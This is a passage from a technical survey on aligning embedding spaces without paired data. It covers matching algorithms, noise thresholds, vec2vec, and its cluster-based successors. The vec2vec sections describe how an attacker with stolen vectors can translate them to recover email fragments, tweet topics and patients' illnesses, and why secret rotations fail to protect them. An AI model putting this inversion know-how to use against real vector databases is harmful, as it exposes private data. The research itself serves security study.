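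The search succeeds only when it starts within about 64° of the correct rotation, a range that covers 36% of all angles. Starts that include a reflection always end in a mirror image. The search can stop at any of the six possible matches, with final errors of 0, 9.0, 15.0, 37.0 (twice) and 50.3, so trying many starts and keeping the result with the lowest error would find the correct match for the triangle.

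Restarting from random rotations becomes impractical in high dimensions. After a random rotation in 768 dimensions, the cosine between a point and its correct position typically has a magnitude of only about 0.04, so almost every start is bad. Schnaus and colleagues note that random starts provide little signal for matching, which is why their method begins by matching clusters.

### Large sets and small batches

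Linear assignment is too slow for hundreds of thousands of points, so Grave, Joulin and Berthet (2018) work in batches in *Unsupervised Alignment of Embeddings with Wasserstein Procrustes*. At each step, they draw b points from each space, match them under the current rotation Q, move Q slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and replace the result with the nearest orthogonal matrix.

*Aligning Embeddings and Geometric Random Graphs* (Even, Ganassali and colleagues, 2024) objects that the two batches are drawn independently and may have almost no inputs in common. Two batches of b inputs drawn from the same n share b²/n on average. With batches of 500 from 10,000 words, that is about 25 words, so 95% of the points in one batch have no true counterpart in the other.

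Grave and colleagues treat the batches as samples from two distributions, so a point's true counterpart doesn't have to be in the batch as long as a similar point is. The method therefore depends on the overall shape of the point cloud, as embedding translation does, and would fail if the cloud were perfectly round. Larger batches approximate the shape better. In English-to-Spanish word translation, raising the batch size from 100 to 1,600 improved accuracy from 68.5% to 76.3% but increased the running time from under two minutes to 22 minutes.

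### Sinkhorn scaling

A soft match divides each point among several candidates. It is a table of nonnegative weights in which every row and every column adds up to 1. Sinkhorn scaling computes one from a table of costs C, such as squared distances, in three steps:

1. Turn each cost into a score, exp(−C/λ), where λ is a positive constant.
2. Divide each row by its sum, then each column by its sum.
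3. Repeat the second step until all the sums are close to 1.

For example, dividing each row of the score matrix [4, 1; 1, 1] by its sum gives [0.80, 0.20; 0.50, 0.50]. Dividing each column of the result by its sum gives [0.62, 0.29; 0.38, 0.71], whose rows no longer add up to 1. Repeating the two steps converges to [2/3, 1/3; 1/3, 2/3].

The result is the soft match that minimizes the total cost minus λ times the match's entropy, which measures how evenly the weights are spread. A smaller λ gives a sharper match. Halving λ squares the scores, which in the example raises the weight from 2/3 to 4/5. As λ approaches zero, the result approaches the solution of the linear assignment problem.

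Sinkhorn scaling is much faster than the Hungarian algorithm on large tables because each pass takes only about n² steps. It can fail if λ is so small that the scores fall below what the computer can represent, or so large that the weights are nearly even and contain little information. With completely even weights and centred data, the matrix XᵀPY in the Procrustes formula is zero, so the rotation is undetermined.

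Sinkhorn scaling solves only for the match, so if the rotation used to compute the costs is wrong, the soft match will be wrong too.

### Quadratic assignment: a match without a rotation

It is possible to eliminate the rotation from the problem. The error that a Procrustes fit leaves depends on the match P only through the sum of the singular values σ₁, …, σ_d of XᵀPY, so the joint problem amounts to finding the match with the largest sum. Grave and colleagues replace the sum with the sum of squares, which depends only on the Gram matrices K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ:

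σ₁² + … + σ_d² = ‖XᵀPY‖² = tr(K P L Pᵀ)

Maximising this is the same as minimising ‖K − PLPᵀ‖², which means reordering the rows and columns of one Gram matrix to make it as close as possible to the other. This is called a quadratic assignment problem because the objective multiplies pairs of decisions, so the value of matching i with j depends on how the other points are matched. This formulation needs no starting rotation, and the two spaces may differ in dimension. For the triangle above, the correct match scores 14,724, and the best wrong one, which swaps B and C, scores 13,401.

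Quadratic assignment is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of n). Finding some approximate solutions is also NP-hard.

A common way round this is to allow soft matches and minimise ‖KP − PL‖². This relaxed problem is convex, so a downhill search reaches the lowest possible value. The solution is usually not a one-to-one match, but a Procrustes fit can turn it into a starting rotation for an alternating search. However, if the data are exactly centred, giving every possible match equal weight makes both KP and PL zero, which solves the relaxed problem but gives no information about the match.

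Grave and colleagues tested this kind of start on pairs of English word-embedding models that differed in only one respect. These are the shares of words correctly matched by their batch method, for words ranked 5,000 to 10,000 in the vocabulary:

| Difference between the two models | Random start | Start from the relaxed problem |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Training text | 0.62 | 1.00 |
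| Size of the context window | 0.39 | 0.987 |
| Training algorithm | 0.59 | 0.985 |

When the models were trained with different algorithms, the relaxed solution matched almost no words correctly, but it was close enough for a search starting from it to succeed.

The choice of words also mattered. For the two training texts, solving the relaxed problem on 2,000 random words gave an accuracy of 0.23, while using the first 2,000 words in each vocabulary gave 0.97. Vocabularies are usually sorted from most to least frequent, so the first 2,000 words of two English vocabularies are largely the same. Word frequency therefore adds useful information to the geometry, but a set of sentence or image embeddings generally has no equivalent.

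### Gromov–Wasserstein

Gromov–Wasserstein is the soft version of quadratic assignment. Let Dᵢₖ be the distance between points i and k in the source space, D′ⱼₗ the distance between points j and l in the target space, and Γ a soft match. The objective is to minimise

Σ (Dᵢₖ − D′ⱼₗ)² Γᵢⱼ Γₖₗ

over all i, j, k and l. If i goes to j and k goes to l, the penalty is the squared difference between the two distances.

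Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Gromov-Wasserstein Alignment of Word Embedding Spaces*, minimise this sum in rounds, using cosine similarities instead of distances. Each round uses the current soft match to compute a cost for every possible pair of points, then applies Sinkhorn scaling to those costs to get the next soft match. The sum has n⁴ terms, but rearranging it reduces a round to about n³ steps.

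The method needs no rotation, but its optimization problem is still non-convex, so it can stop at a wrong match. It also assumes that distances in the two spaces are comparable. On English and Spanish vectors trained on dissimilar collections of text, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola translated only 12.5% of words correctly. Rescaling the two similarity tables to the same range raised this to 37.6%. Memory also limits the method. Their computer could handle 20,000 words per language, so they matched that many and mapped the rest with a Procrustes fit.

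An alternating search can also start from a Gromov–Wasserstein match. Adamo, Corneli and colleagues (2025), in *An in depth look at the Procrustes-Wasserstein distance*, compared this start with others on two- and three-dimensional shapes. They made 50 altered copies of a shape by adding points and noise, shuffling the points, and rotating and reflecting the result. Starting from a Gromov–Wasserstein match usually led to the correct answer. Matching the principal axes and trying every combination of signs worked poorly, especially in three dimensions.

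The most reliable initial match in these tests came from a graph that joins nearby points. Adamo and colleagues computed the graph's Fiedler vector, which assigns each point a number that changes as slowly as possible between neighbours, and matched points with similar numbers. On an elongated shape, these numbers order the points from one end to the other. Clouds of embeddings in hundreds of dimensions may have no such clear ordering, so the result may not hold for them.

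### Translating words without a dictionary, 2017–2019

Most of these methods came into embedding research through word translation, where the aim was to fit the map without the dictionary that Mikolov and later researchers had used.

Conneau and colleagues (2017) used adversarial training. They trained a discriminator network to tell mapped source vectors from real target vectors, and adjusted the map to make this as hard as possible. They then refined the map by repeatedly collecting pairs of words that were each other's nearest neighbours across the two languages and fitting a Procrustes map to those pairs. As Grave and colleagues point out, this refinement is a form of iterative closest point, so the adversarial training mainly provides a good starting point. Meng Zhang and colleagues also used adversarial training in 2017, to find a starting point for an alternating search based on the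 Wasserstein distance.

Hoshen and Wolf (2018) dropped the discriminator and ran iterative closest point from hundreds of random starts based on a randomised version of principal component analysis. Grave and colleagues needed only one run, which they started by solving the relaxed problem on the 2,500 most frequent words.

The table shows the percentage of words for which the first translation was correct. The first four rows are figures from Grave and colleagues after refinement, and the last is from Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, who did not refine their map:

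| Method | Starting information | English–Spanish | English–French | English–German | English–Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procrustes fit | A dictionary | 82.7 | 82.7 | 74.8 | 51.3 |
| Conneau and colleagues | Adversarial training | 81.7 | 82.3 | 74.0 | 44.0 |
| Hoshen and Wolf | Hundreds of random starts | 82.1 | 82.3 | 74.7 | 47.5 |
| Grave and colleagues | Relaxed problem on frequent words | 82.8 | 82.6 | 75.4 | 43.7 |
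| Gromov–Wasserstein | Similarities within each language | 81.7 | 81.3 | 71.9 | 45.1 |

For Spanish, French and German, the methods without a dictionary came close to the Procrustes fit with one, and sometimes slightly exceeded it. The dictionaries were small and contained errors, which limited the supervised fit. Russian was harder for every method, and its published scores differ. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola give 52.4 for the method of Conneau and colleagues, compared with 44.0 in the table. This gap is larger than any between the dictionary-free methods, so the Russian column is a poor basis for ranking them.

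Much of the difference between the initial alignments disappears after refinement. Without refinement, the adversarial method scored 75.7 from English to Spanish and the method of Grave and colleagues scored 79.8, compared with 81.1 for the dictionary. On the same four-core processor, the method of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola took an average of 37 minutes per pair of languages, and the adversarial method took 957.

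These figures also depend on how one looks up the nearest neighbour. In high dimensions, some vectors are hubs, which are close to a disproportionate number of others and so appear as the translation of many unrelated words. Conneau and colleagues corrected for this with a score called CSLS:

CSLS(u, v) = 2 cos(u, v) − r(u) − r(v)

where r is a word's average cosine with its nearest neighbours in the other language, usually ten of them. A hub has a high r, which lowers its score. For French to English, CSLS raised the unrefined accuracy of Grave and colleagues' method from 72.1% to 78.0%, and that of the dictionary-based fit from 80.0% to 84.0%.

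Wikipedia in several European languages is a favourable test, because the texts cover similar subjects. Results were much worse with more distant languages or less similar texts.

### How much noise the joint problem tolerates

The experiments do not show whether a failed search missed a solution or whether the data were too noisy to contain one. To separate these cases, Even and colleagues study random points. The source points are standard Gaussian vectors in d dimensions, and each target is a rotated source point with added noise:

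yᵢ = Q x_π(i) + σzᵢ

Here π(i) is the unknown counterpart of i, zᵢ is another standard Gaussian vector, and σ is the noise level. Both sets contain the same points, so matching is possible even though the Gaussian distribution is rotationally symmetric.

The amount of noise that matching can tolerate depends on how d compares with the logarithm of n. When d is much smaller, the chance that a given pair of points lies within a small distance r of each other is roughly proportional to rᵈ. A typical point's nearest neighbour is therefore about n^(−1/d) away, and the closest of the roughly n² pairs is about n^(−2/d) apart. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Random Graph Matching in Geometric Models*, prove that these two distances are also the limits on the noise. Matching nearly all the points requires σ to be well below n^(−1/d), and matching every point requires it to be well below n^(−2/d).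 For 10,000 points in the plane, the limits are about 0.01 and 0.0001, whether or not the rotation is known.

Finding the rotation is less demanding than finding the exact match, because confusing two neighbouring points hardly affects the fit. Even and colleagues prove that when d is small, the rotation can be recovered approximately, and each point matched to one near its true partner, if σ is well below 1/√d. This limit does not shrink as points are added. Their method counts the points of each cloud that lie in each of many narrow cones and compares the counts. The number of cones grows exponentially with d.

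Fast algorithms exist for small d. Wang and colleagues try a fine grid of rotations and solve a linear assignment problem for each one, which takes polynomial time if d is fixed. Umeyama published a spectral method in 1988 that matches the eigenvectors of the two Gram matrices. Gong and Li proved in 2024 that this method reaches the noise limits to within a factor of d³. But it has to try every combination of eigenvector signs, so its running time includes a factor of 2ᵈ.

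Text embeddings belong to the opposite case. For a million inputs, the natural logarithm of n is about 14, far below 768. Points are then well separated, and matching tolerates much more noise. It is convenient to measure the noise by

ρ = 1/√(1 + σ²)

which in high dimensions is approximately the cosine between a target point and its correctly rotated source point. Niu, Schramm and Xu (2026), in *High-Dimensional Procrustes Matching via Tree Counts*, prove that the data determine the exact match if ρ² is at least a constant times the larger of

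(log n)/d and √((log n)/n)

For a million points in 768 dimensions, the larger of these is about 0.018, up to an unspecified constant. Unless d is very large compared with √n, no method can do better by more than a constant factor, even if it knows the rotation. So an unknown rotation makes matching only slightly harder in principle, and the difficulty is computational.

Even and colleagues tried to narrow this gap with an algorithm called Ping-Pong, which solves the relaxed quadratic assignment problem, then alternates between Procrustes fits and linear assignment. In their simulations it mostly did better than the method of Grave and colleagues, but their proven guarantees are much weaker. To guarantee that a single round matches all but a fraction δ of the points, they need the noise level σ to be at most n^(−13/δ). For 1,000 points and δ = 0.1, this limit is 10⁻³⁹⁰. A separate result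 for high dimensions removes the dependence on δ, but still requires the noise to shrink as a power of n.

Niu and colleagues gave the first polynomial-time algorithm that works at a constant noise level. It finds the exact match with high probability when ρ² > 0.58 (σ² below about 0.72) and d is at least a certain power of log n. The algorithm gives every point a list of numbers that rotation hardly affects, then matches points with similar lists. Each number corresponds to a tree, a branching diagram without loops. Roughly, the algorithm places the root of the tree on the given point and the other nodes on other points, multiplies the dot products along all the branches, and sums the results over all placements.

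The threshold comes from counting trees. The number of different trees with k branches grows like (1/0.338)ᵏ, while the usable signal from each one shrinks like ρ⁴ᵏ. Combining them works if the number of trees grows faster than the signal shrinks, which requires ρ⁴ > 0.338, or ρ² > 0.58.

*Graph Matching in Random Geometric Graphs I* (Huang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) removed this threshold a few months later. For vectors of length one in sufficiently high dimensions, its algorithm finds the exact match in polynomial time for any fixed ρ above zero. It works even when given only whether each dot product exceeds a cutoff. For every possible guess of the counterparts of K points, the algorithm counts paths that pass by these points in different orders. Increasing K makes the number of different paths grow fast enough to compensate for a weak signal.

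The running time is polynomial, about n^(K+2), but the constants in the proof require K to exceed 400 even for ρ = 1, and to be larger still for noisier data. Huang and colleagues also give evidence that the running time has to rise as ρ falls towards zero, so there is probably still a gap between what the data determine and what a fast algorithm can find.

For real embeddings, these thresholds are only a rough guide. Dar's unpaired alignment of gtr with e5, described earlier, had a mean cosine of 0.49 after centring. Treating this as ρ gives ρ² = 0.24, well below the 0.58 that Niu and colleagues' result requires, yet the alignment's top-1 accuracy was 0.98. Unlike a round Gaussian, real clouds have clusters and uneven variances, which a search can use. But the theory also assumes that every point has a counterpart and that the noise is independent across points, and neither is true when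 the two models have embedded different texts.

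## Learning to translate embeddings without pairs: vec2vec

Most of the matching methods above rely on two models having embedded the same inputs, or nearly the same. For vec2vec, Jha and colleagues consider an attacker who usually has no such overlap. The attacker holds stolen vectors uᵢ = M₁(dᵢ) but cannot run new texts through the unknown model M₁. They can query a different model, M₂, with any text, and they know something general about the hidden documents dᵢ, such as that they are in English. The attacker wants a function F for which F(uᵢ) is close to M₂(dᵢ). They could then take tools that work on M₂'s vectors, such as programs that reconstruct a text from its embedding, and apply them to the translated vectors F(uᵢ).

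No text has gone through both models, so the attacker cannot measure how far F(uᵢ) is from the right answer. Training has to rely on properties that a correct translation would have.

### Adapters around a shared network

vec2vec consists of five neural networks. Two input adapters, A₁ and A₂, convert vectors from M₁ and M₂ into a common latent space, an intermediate space whose coordinates emerge during training. A shared network T transforms the latent vectors, and two output adapters, B₁ and B₂, convert the results into vectors for M₁ or M₂. Combining these parts gives four functions, written so that the rightmost part acts first:

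| Function | Path | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| F₁ | B₂ ∘ T ∘ A₁ | Translate from M₁ to M₂ |
| F₂ | B₁ ∘ T ∘ A₂ | Translate from M₂ to M₁ |
| R₁ | B₁ ∘ T ∘ A₁ | Rebuild a vector of M₁ |
| R₂ | B₂ ∘ T ∘ A₂ | Rebuild a vector of M₂ |

vec2vec must use the same latent vector both to translate an embedding and to rebuild it. The design borrows from methods that translate between two collections of unpaired images. Those methods use convolutions, which exploit the relationship between neighbouring pixels. The coordinates of an embedding have no such order, so vec2vec uses multilayer perceptrons, which alternate linear maps with simple nonlinear functions. This architecture does not require the translation to be a rotation, or even linear.

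### What each loss rules out

The adversarial loss makes translated vectors resemble genuine ones. As in the word-translation method of Conneau and colleagues, it relies on a discriminator D, which here estimates the probability that a vector really came from the target model. For translation into M₂, the standard form of this loss is

E[log D(v)] + E[log(1 − D(F₁(u)))]

where E is an average over the training data, v is a genuine vector of M₂ and u a vector of M₁. The discriminator trains to raise this quantity and the translator trains to lower it. vec2vec has one discriminator for each output space and two more for the latent space, where vectors from both models should look alike.

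A discriminator tests only whether the translated embeddings as a whole are distributed like real ones. Suppose both collections contain equal numbers of texts about sport, cooking and law, in three clusters of the same shape. A translator could then send sport to cooking, cooking to law and law to sport without the discriminators detecting the error.

The reconstruction loss is the average of ‖R₁(u) − u‖², plus the same quantity for M₂. It keeps the networks from discarding information on the way through the latent space. The cycle-consistency loss does something similar for a round trip through the other model's space:

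E‖F₂(F₁(u)) − u‖² + E‖F₁(F₂(v)) − v‖²

This penalises a translator that merges different inputs, because F₂ could not separate them again. It does not rule out the mixed-up clusters, since F₂ could send each one back to where it came from.

The remaining loss, vector space preservation, compares dot products before and after translation. For a batch of B vectors from M₁ it is

(1/B) Σᵢ Σⱼ (uᵢ·uⱼ − F₁(uᵢ)·F₁(uⱼ))²

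with a matching term for F₂. This is the loss that asks for an approximate isometry. If it were zero on the whole data set, the vectors would have the same Gram matrix before and after translation, so F₁ would act on them as an orthogonal map. The mixed-up clusters would then be possible only if all three were equally far apart.

The Procrustes fit enforces orthogonality exactly, whereas vec2vec only penalises departures from it. Some departure is probably necessary, because unrelated texts have different typical cosines in different models. The optimal-transport baseline, whose output is often little better than an average target vector, had a mean cosine of about 0.83 with e5's vectors and 0.70 with gtr's. By the earlier calculation for a shared component, two unrelated texts would have a cosine of roughly 0.7 in e5 and 0.5 in gtr. No map between these models can preserve every dot product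 and also produce vectors distributed like the target model's.

The reconstruction, cycle consistency and vector space preservation losses together cannot determine the correct rotation. With perfect reconstruction, setting F₁(u) = Qu and F₂(v) = Qᵀv makes all three losses zero for any orthogonal matrix Q. Only the discriminators can distinguish the correct rotation from the others.

### Accuracy on held-out text

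Jha and colleagues tested all ten pairings of five text models. Gte, e5 and stella are based on BERT, gtr is based on T5, and granite is based on RoBERTa, a separately pretrained relative of BERT. All five produce 768-dimensional vectors. The two separate sets of a million training texts consisted of 64-token passages from Natural Questions, a collection of search queries with answers from Wikipedia. For testing, the researchers translated the vectors of 65,536 other texts and looked for each one's true counterpart among 8,192 candidates.

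| Source → target | Mean cosine | Top-1 accuracy | Mean rank | Top-1 accuracy with no map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| granite → gtr | 0.80 | 0.99 | 1.19 | 0.00 |
| stella → gtr | 0.82 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 0.00 |
| gtr → gte | 0.87 | 0.93 | 2.31 | 0.00 |
| e5 → gtr | 0.74 | 0.82 | 2.56 | 0.00 |
| stella → gte | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| stella → e5 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| gte → e5 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 5.19 | 1.00 |

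Top-1 accuracy ranged from 0.82 to 1.00 across the 14 directions between models with different bases, compared with zero in all 14 without a map.

The highest cosine, 0.92, was from stella to gte, whose vectors match perfectly without a map. Between models with different bases, the highest was 0.87. In the six directions within the BERT group, vec2vec brought the vectors closer to their targets but hardly improved retrieval, which was already nearly perfect. From gte to e5, it made the mean rank worse.

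The optimal-transport baseline improved between versions of the paper. For translation from gte to gtr, its mean rank was 4,078, no better than guessing, in an earlier version and 3,064 in the version revised in January 2026. vec2vec had a mean rank of 2.64 for the same pair.

An extra experiment paired gte with a Qwen embedding model that is 37 times its size and produces vectors of a different dimension. Top-1 accuracy was 0.92 from gte to Qwen and 0.88 in the other direction, though among only 1,024 candidates. The translator took 20 days to train on an A100, a data-centre GPU.

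### Unstable training

The main results come from the best of several training runs, each with different random starting weights. To find out how much this selection mattered, Jha and colleagues trained 30 translators for ten passes over the data, 15 between models with a common base and 15 between models with different bases. With a common base, 14 runs reached a top-1 accuracy of at least 0.80 and the other reached 0.72. With different bases, only three reached 0.80. *Vec2Vec*, the guide to the published code, warns users that they may need to try several random seeds.

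An attacker can repeat the training. If one run in five succeeds, ten runs give an 89% chance of at least one success. Full training runs usually took between one and seven days, so repeating them is slow but feasible. The attacker would also have to recognise a successful run without any pairs to check it against. In word translation, measures computed from unpaired data can often identify the good runs, but an attacker would need to know that they also work for text embeddings.

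The instability also weakens an experiment meant to show that every part of vec2vec is necessary. Jha and colleagues trained variants for gte to gtr with one or more parts removed:

| Variant | Mean cosine | Top-1 accuracy | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.75 | 0.91 | 2.64 |
| No vector space preservation | 0.58 | 0.00 | 4,197 |
| No cycle consistency | 0.50 | 0.00 | 3,941 |
| No latent discriminators | 0.49 | 0.00 | 3,897 |
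| Neither vector space preservation nor cycle consistency | 0.47 | 0.00 | 3,365 |
| No tuning of the training settings | 0.50 | 0.00 | 4,012 |

Every variant failed, but this is not decisive because the full method also fails often. The paper's tally of trained models appears to include only one full run of each variant. If each run had a one-in-five chance of success, all five variants would fail about a third of the time even if none of the missing parts mattered. The losses have clear purposes in theory, but measuring their effects would require several runs of each variant.

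The amount of data matters too. With a million vectors from gtr but only 50,000 from gte, top-1 accuracy was 0.81, compared with 0.92 for a million from each. With 10,000 from gte, it fell to 0.01 and the mean rank rose to 1,462. On Hacker News, Morris wrote that a few thousand vectors are enough to decode any embeddings, which these figures do not support. (With a linear map in place of the adversarial networks, Dar later needed far less data and computing time.)

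### Tweets and medical records

Jha and colleagues then applied the same translators to two kinds of text that they had not trained on: 800 tweets and 8,192 hospital records from a collection called MIMIC. The table shows top-1 accuracy, except in the last column:

| Source → target | Wikipedia text | Tweets | Medical records | Medical records, no map | Mean cosine, Wikipedia text and medical records |
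|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| granite → gtr | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.80, 0.74 |
| granite → gte | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.87, 0.85 |
| gtr → e5 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.83, 0.82 |
| gte → e5 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.54 | 0.98 | 0.87, 0.86 |
| e5 → gte | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.90, 0.87 |

Accuracy on tweets stayed high for most pairs, partly because there were only a tenth as many candidates. On medical records it dropped sharply. Between models with different bases, it ranged from 0.01 to 0.60, and the mean rank ranged from about 18 to 1,414. Even the worst mean rank is much better than the 4,096 expected by chance, so the translations retained some information about the records. The cosines barely changed. From granite to gte, for example, the cosine fell by only 0.02 while top-1 accuracy fell from 0.95 to 0.08.

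Medical records are harder to tell apart than general texts because they resemble one another more, but that can't fully explain the errors. From e5 to gte, accuracy at identifying the right record was 98% with the unmapped vectors and only 60% with the translated ones, so the translator lost or distorted information that the source vectors contained. Training on Wikipedia text does little to constrain the network in the region where medical records lie, as with other loose classes of map.

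The test also differs from a real theft because the translator was trained on a million of the source model's vectors for Wikipedia text, which an attacker who cannot query that model could not produce. An attacker with only a hospital's database would have to train on the hospital's vectors, and might not have similar texts to run through the known model.

In *Generalizable and Composable Multi-Model Embedding Translation*, Yang and Cao describe unfamiliar inputs as a general problem for embedding translators. They find that errors also grow when a database mixes vectors from several models or when one translation feeds into another. They propose a confidence score based on the geometry of the vectors.

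### Translating to and from CLIP

The image-and-text model CLIP produces vectors with 512 dimensions instead of 768. vec2vec's results with CLIP depended heavily on the other model. Top-1 accuracy was 0.72 from CLIP to granite, with a mean rank of 4.5, and 0.61 from CLIP to stella. It was lower in the opposite direction, at 0.35 from granite and 0.31 from stella. With gte and e5, top-1 accuracy was 0.01 or less in both directions.

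It is hard to explain by geometry alone why stella works and gte does not, since those two models match each other easily. For each pair, a single trained model translates in both directions, so one failed training run could explain both poor results.

CLIP places images and captions in one space, so translating a text-only model's embeddings into that space should make it possible to search for images with them. Jha and colleagues embedded 5,000 captions with granite, translated them using a translator trained only on text, and compared them with CLIP's vectors for the corresponding photographs. The right photograph was among the nearest 16 for 23% of the captions, compared with 75% for CLIP's own caption vectors and 0.3% expected from random guessing.

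### What stored vectors reveal

An attacker may be able to learn what a text is about from an inexact translation of its stolen vector. Jha and colleagues tested this by embedding the names of possible topics with the known model and choosing the name closest to each translated vector. For each tweet, they guessed one of 19 topics. When the two models had different bases, the guess was correct for 24 to 37% of tweets, compared with 4 to 22% for untranslated vectors.

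Genuine vectors from the target models scored 24 to 34%, lower than some of the translated vectors. Translation cannot add information about a tweet, so the topic names probably just happen to be better placed for this test in some spaces than in others. The test is therefore only a rough measure of translation quality.

The medical test used 2,673 disease descriptions and counted a record as a success if at least one of ten guesses was right. Between models with different bases, the success rate was 9 to 36%. This was higher than without translation in 12 of the 14 directions, but far below the 76 to 100% for genuine vectors. The translated vectors still revealed some information about patients' illnesses, including conditions that never appeared in the translator's training data.

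Jha and colleagues also tried to recover the texts themselves. They translated the embeddings of 50 emails from Enron, a defunct energy company whose internal messages are public, and passed them to an existing program that reconstructs text without being trained for each embedding model. GPT-4o, a language model, judged that the reconstructions leaked some information about as many as 80% of the emails with the best pairs of embedding models, and up to 67% of the tweets in a similar test.

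A reconstruction counts toward these percentages if it gets just one detail right, which is a low bar. An email with the subject "Enron Bashing on Frontline" came back as "Some emails discussing NROn Employee/s Complaint To the Public". A request to approve an expense report became a mention of an upcoming expense statement. Other reconstructions contained names of people and companies. On the project's website, Jha and colleagues say that vector databases reveal "(almost) as much as their inputs", but the experiments recovered only fragments and topics of documents. Fragments can still be damaging if the database holds medical or legal files.

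The results contradict the common security assumption that an attacker needs access to the embedding model. Cursor, a code editor that stores embeddings of its users' code, wrote in a security policy quoted by Morris that current attacks relied on this access. vec2vec uses only the vectors and a different model.

### Why a secret rotation does not protect the vectors

A company might multiply all its embeddings by a secret orthogonal matrix R before storing them. Its own searches would still work, because R preserves dot products. Morris recalled a startup founder who planned to protect customers' data this way and said vec2vec can undo the rotation.

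Jha and colleagues did not test a deliberately rotated database, but their method gives good reason to believe this. Suppose that the input adapter A₁ and the output adapter B₁ work for the original vectors. They will also work for the rotated ones if A₁ first applies Rᵀ and B₁ applies R at the end. The adapters' linear layers can include these steps, and the discriminator for M₁'s vectors can compensate for the rotation in the same way. Every loss then has the same value as before. The rotated problem therefore has as good a solution as the original, and the attacker can search for it without knowing R.

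Two models with different bases already have unrelated orientations, so vec2vec has to find an unknown rotation whenever it translates between them. A secret rotation would add little there, but it would make a difference for models with a common base, such as gte and e5. An attacker could no longer compare their vectors directly and would have to train a translator, which is an unstable process. The rotation would make an attack harder, but it is not encryption.

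Morris said the team had not tried other defences. He expected that anything that made the vectors harder to decode would also make them less useful for search.

### The dispute over priority

Jha and colleagues call vec2vec the first method to translate text embeddings without paired data. Several readers on Hacker News objected. One pointed out that researchers had been aligning embeddings without supervision since about 2016. Another, who had worked on machine translation without paired data, complained that the paper gave this research only a few lines and did not compare vec2vec with two established tools, vecmap and the alignment code for FastText. Morris agreed that the paper should cite both. He added that many of the older methods need a small starting dictionary, and invited the critic to test them in vec2vec's code.

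The paper's main defence is that translation differs from matching, since in word translation most vectors have a counterpart in the other vocabulary. However, the methods differ less than the data do. Conneau and colleagues' adversarial method also learns a map that can be applied to new vectors, and Grave and colleagues' batch method does not need a point's counterpart to be in the batch. Some of vec2vec's components also had precedents in word translation. In *Unsupervised Word Translation*, Mohiuddin and Joty (2020) trained an autoencoder for each language and used adversarial training to map the latent codes of one onto those of the other, because they doubted that the embedding spaces of different languages have the same shape. They also added further constraints to guide the map.

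Jha and colleagues still claimed to be first when the paper appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. The claim is fair for models of whole texts trained on collections with no text in common, but too broad if it covers all alignment of embeddings without pairs. The revised paper cites the research behind vecmap and the FastText tool but still uses optimal-transport solvers as baselines, so it is unclear how much of vec2vec's success came from the new method and how much from applying an old idea to better embeddings.

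## Clusters as landmarks: mini-vec2vec and GeoWarP

vec2vec leaves the search for the right rotation to its discriminators, which makes training slow and unreliable. Two later methods do without adversarial training and return to the tools of the matching problem. Dar published mini-vec2vec in 2025, and Schnaus and colleagues published GeoWarP in October 2026. In both cases the two models have embedded different inputs, so no point has an exact counterpart to match. Both methods start by matching clusters of points instead.

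### Why cluster centres can be matched

Suppose two models embed samples of encyclopedia passages that have no passages in common but both cover football, law and finance. If each model places passages on the same topic near each other, clustering the two samples separately should produce similar groups. The centre of the football cluster in one space (the average of its vectors) should then roughly correspond to the centre of the football cluster in the other.

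Averaging removes most of the difference between the samples. Dar split about 26,000 sentences per space into 20 clusters, an average of about 1,300 sentences each. The mean of 1,300 independent points typically differs from the true mean of their group by about 1/36 of the points' spread. The boundaries between clusters cause more error, because k-means, the usual clustering algorithm, starts from random centres, and one run may split a topic that another run merges with its neighbour.

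There are 20! ways to match 20 centres, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. For 26,000 points, the number has more than 100,000 digits. A search that improves a match by swapping two partners has 190 possible swaps at each step with 20 centres and more than 300 million with 26,000 points. Dar argues that the small number of centres probably improves the result as well as the speed, because near-optimal matches are easier to find.

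The distances between the centres still have to be unequal, as with any landmarks whose match is unknown. But Syrota, Lopez I Serrano and colleagues (2026) point out in *Identifiable alignment of unpaired representations* that contrastive training pushes embeddings towards an even spread over a sphere, and every rotation maps a perfectly even spread onto itself. Cluster matching therefore depends on real embeddings being less evenly spread than they would be if training fully minimised the loss.

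### mini-vec2vec step by step

1. Centre the vectors in each space and scale them to length one.
2. Run k-means with 20 clusters in each space, and compute the cosines between the centres within each space.
3. Find the match between the two sets of centres that makes the two tables of cosines agree best.
4. Repeat the second and third steps 30 times with new random starts.
5. Describe every vector by its cosines with all 600 matched centres, and find the 50 target vectors whose descriptions are most like that of each source vector.
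6. Pair each source vector with the average of its 50 target vectors, and fit an orthogonal matrix to these pairs with the Procrustes formula.
7. Refine the matrix in two stages.

The third step is a quadratic assignment problem. If the source centres are a₁, a₂, … and the target centres are b₁, b₂, …, it looks for the match π with the largest value of

Σᵢⱼ cos(aᵢ, aⱼ) cos(b_π(i), b_π(j))

For example, suppose that law and finance have a cosine of 0.5 in the source space, finance and football 0.1, and law and football −0.4. (Negative cosines are common after centring.) In the target space, clusters 1 and 2 have a cosine of −0.3, clusters 1 and 3 have 0.2, and clusters 2 and 3 have 0.4. Matching law with 2, finance with 3 and football with 1 gives

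0.5 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.2 + (−0.4) × (−0.3) = 0.34

when each pair of clusters counts once. Exchanging law and football lowers the total to 0.26, and the other four matches score lower still. The method never needs to know what the topics are.

Dar solves the problem with 2-opt, which starts from a random match and swaps two partners whenever the swap raises the total. Because 2-opt can stop at a wrong match, Dar runs it 30 times for each pair of clusterings and keeps the best result.

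Even the best match may be partly wrong if the two clusterings differ, so the method repeats the clustering. A vector's cosines with the 600 centres form a relative representation, with the centres as anchors. Wrongly matched centres add noise to the comparison, but different runs are unlikely to make the same mistakes, and correctly matched centres all favour the same neighbours.

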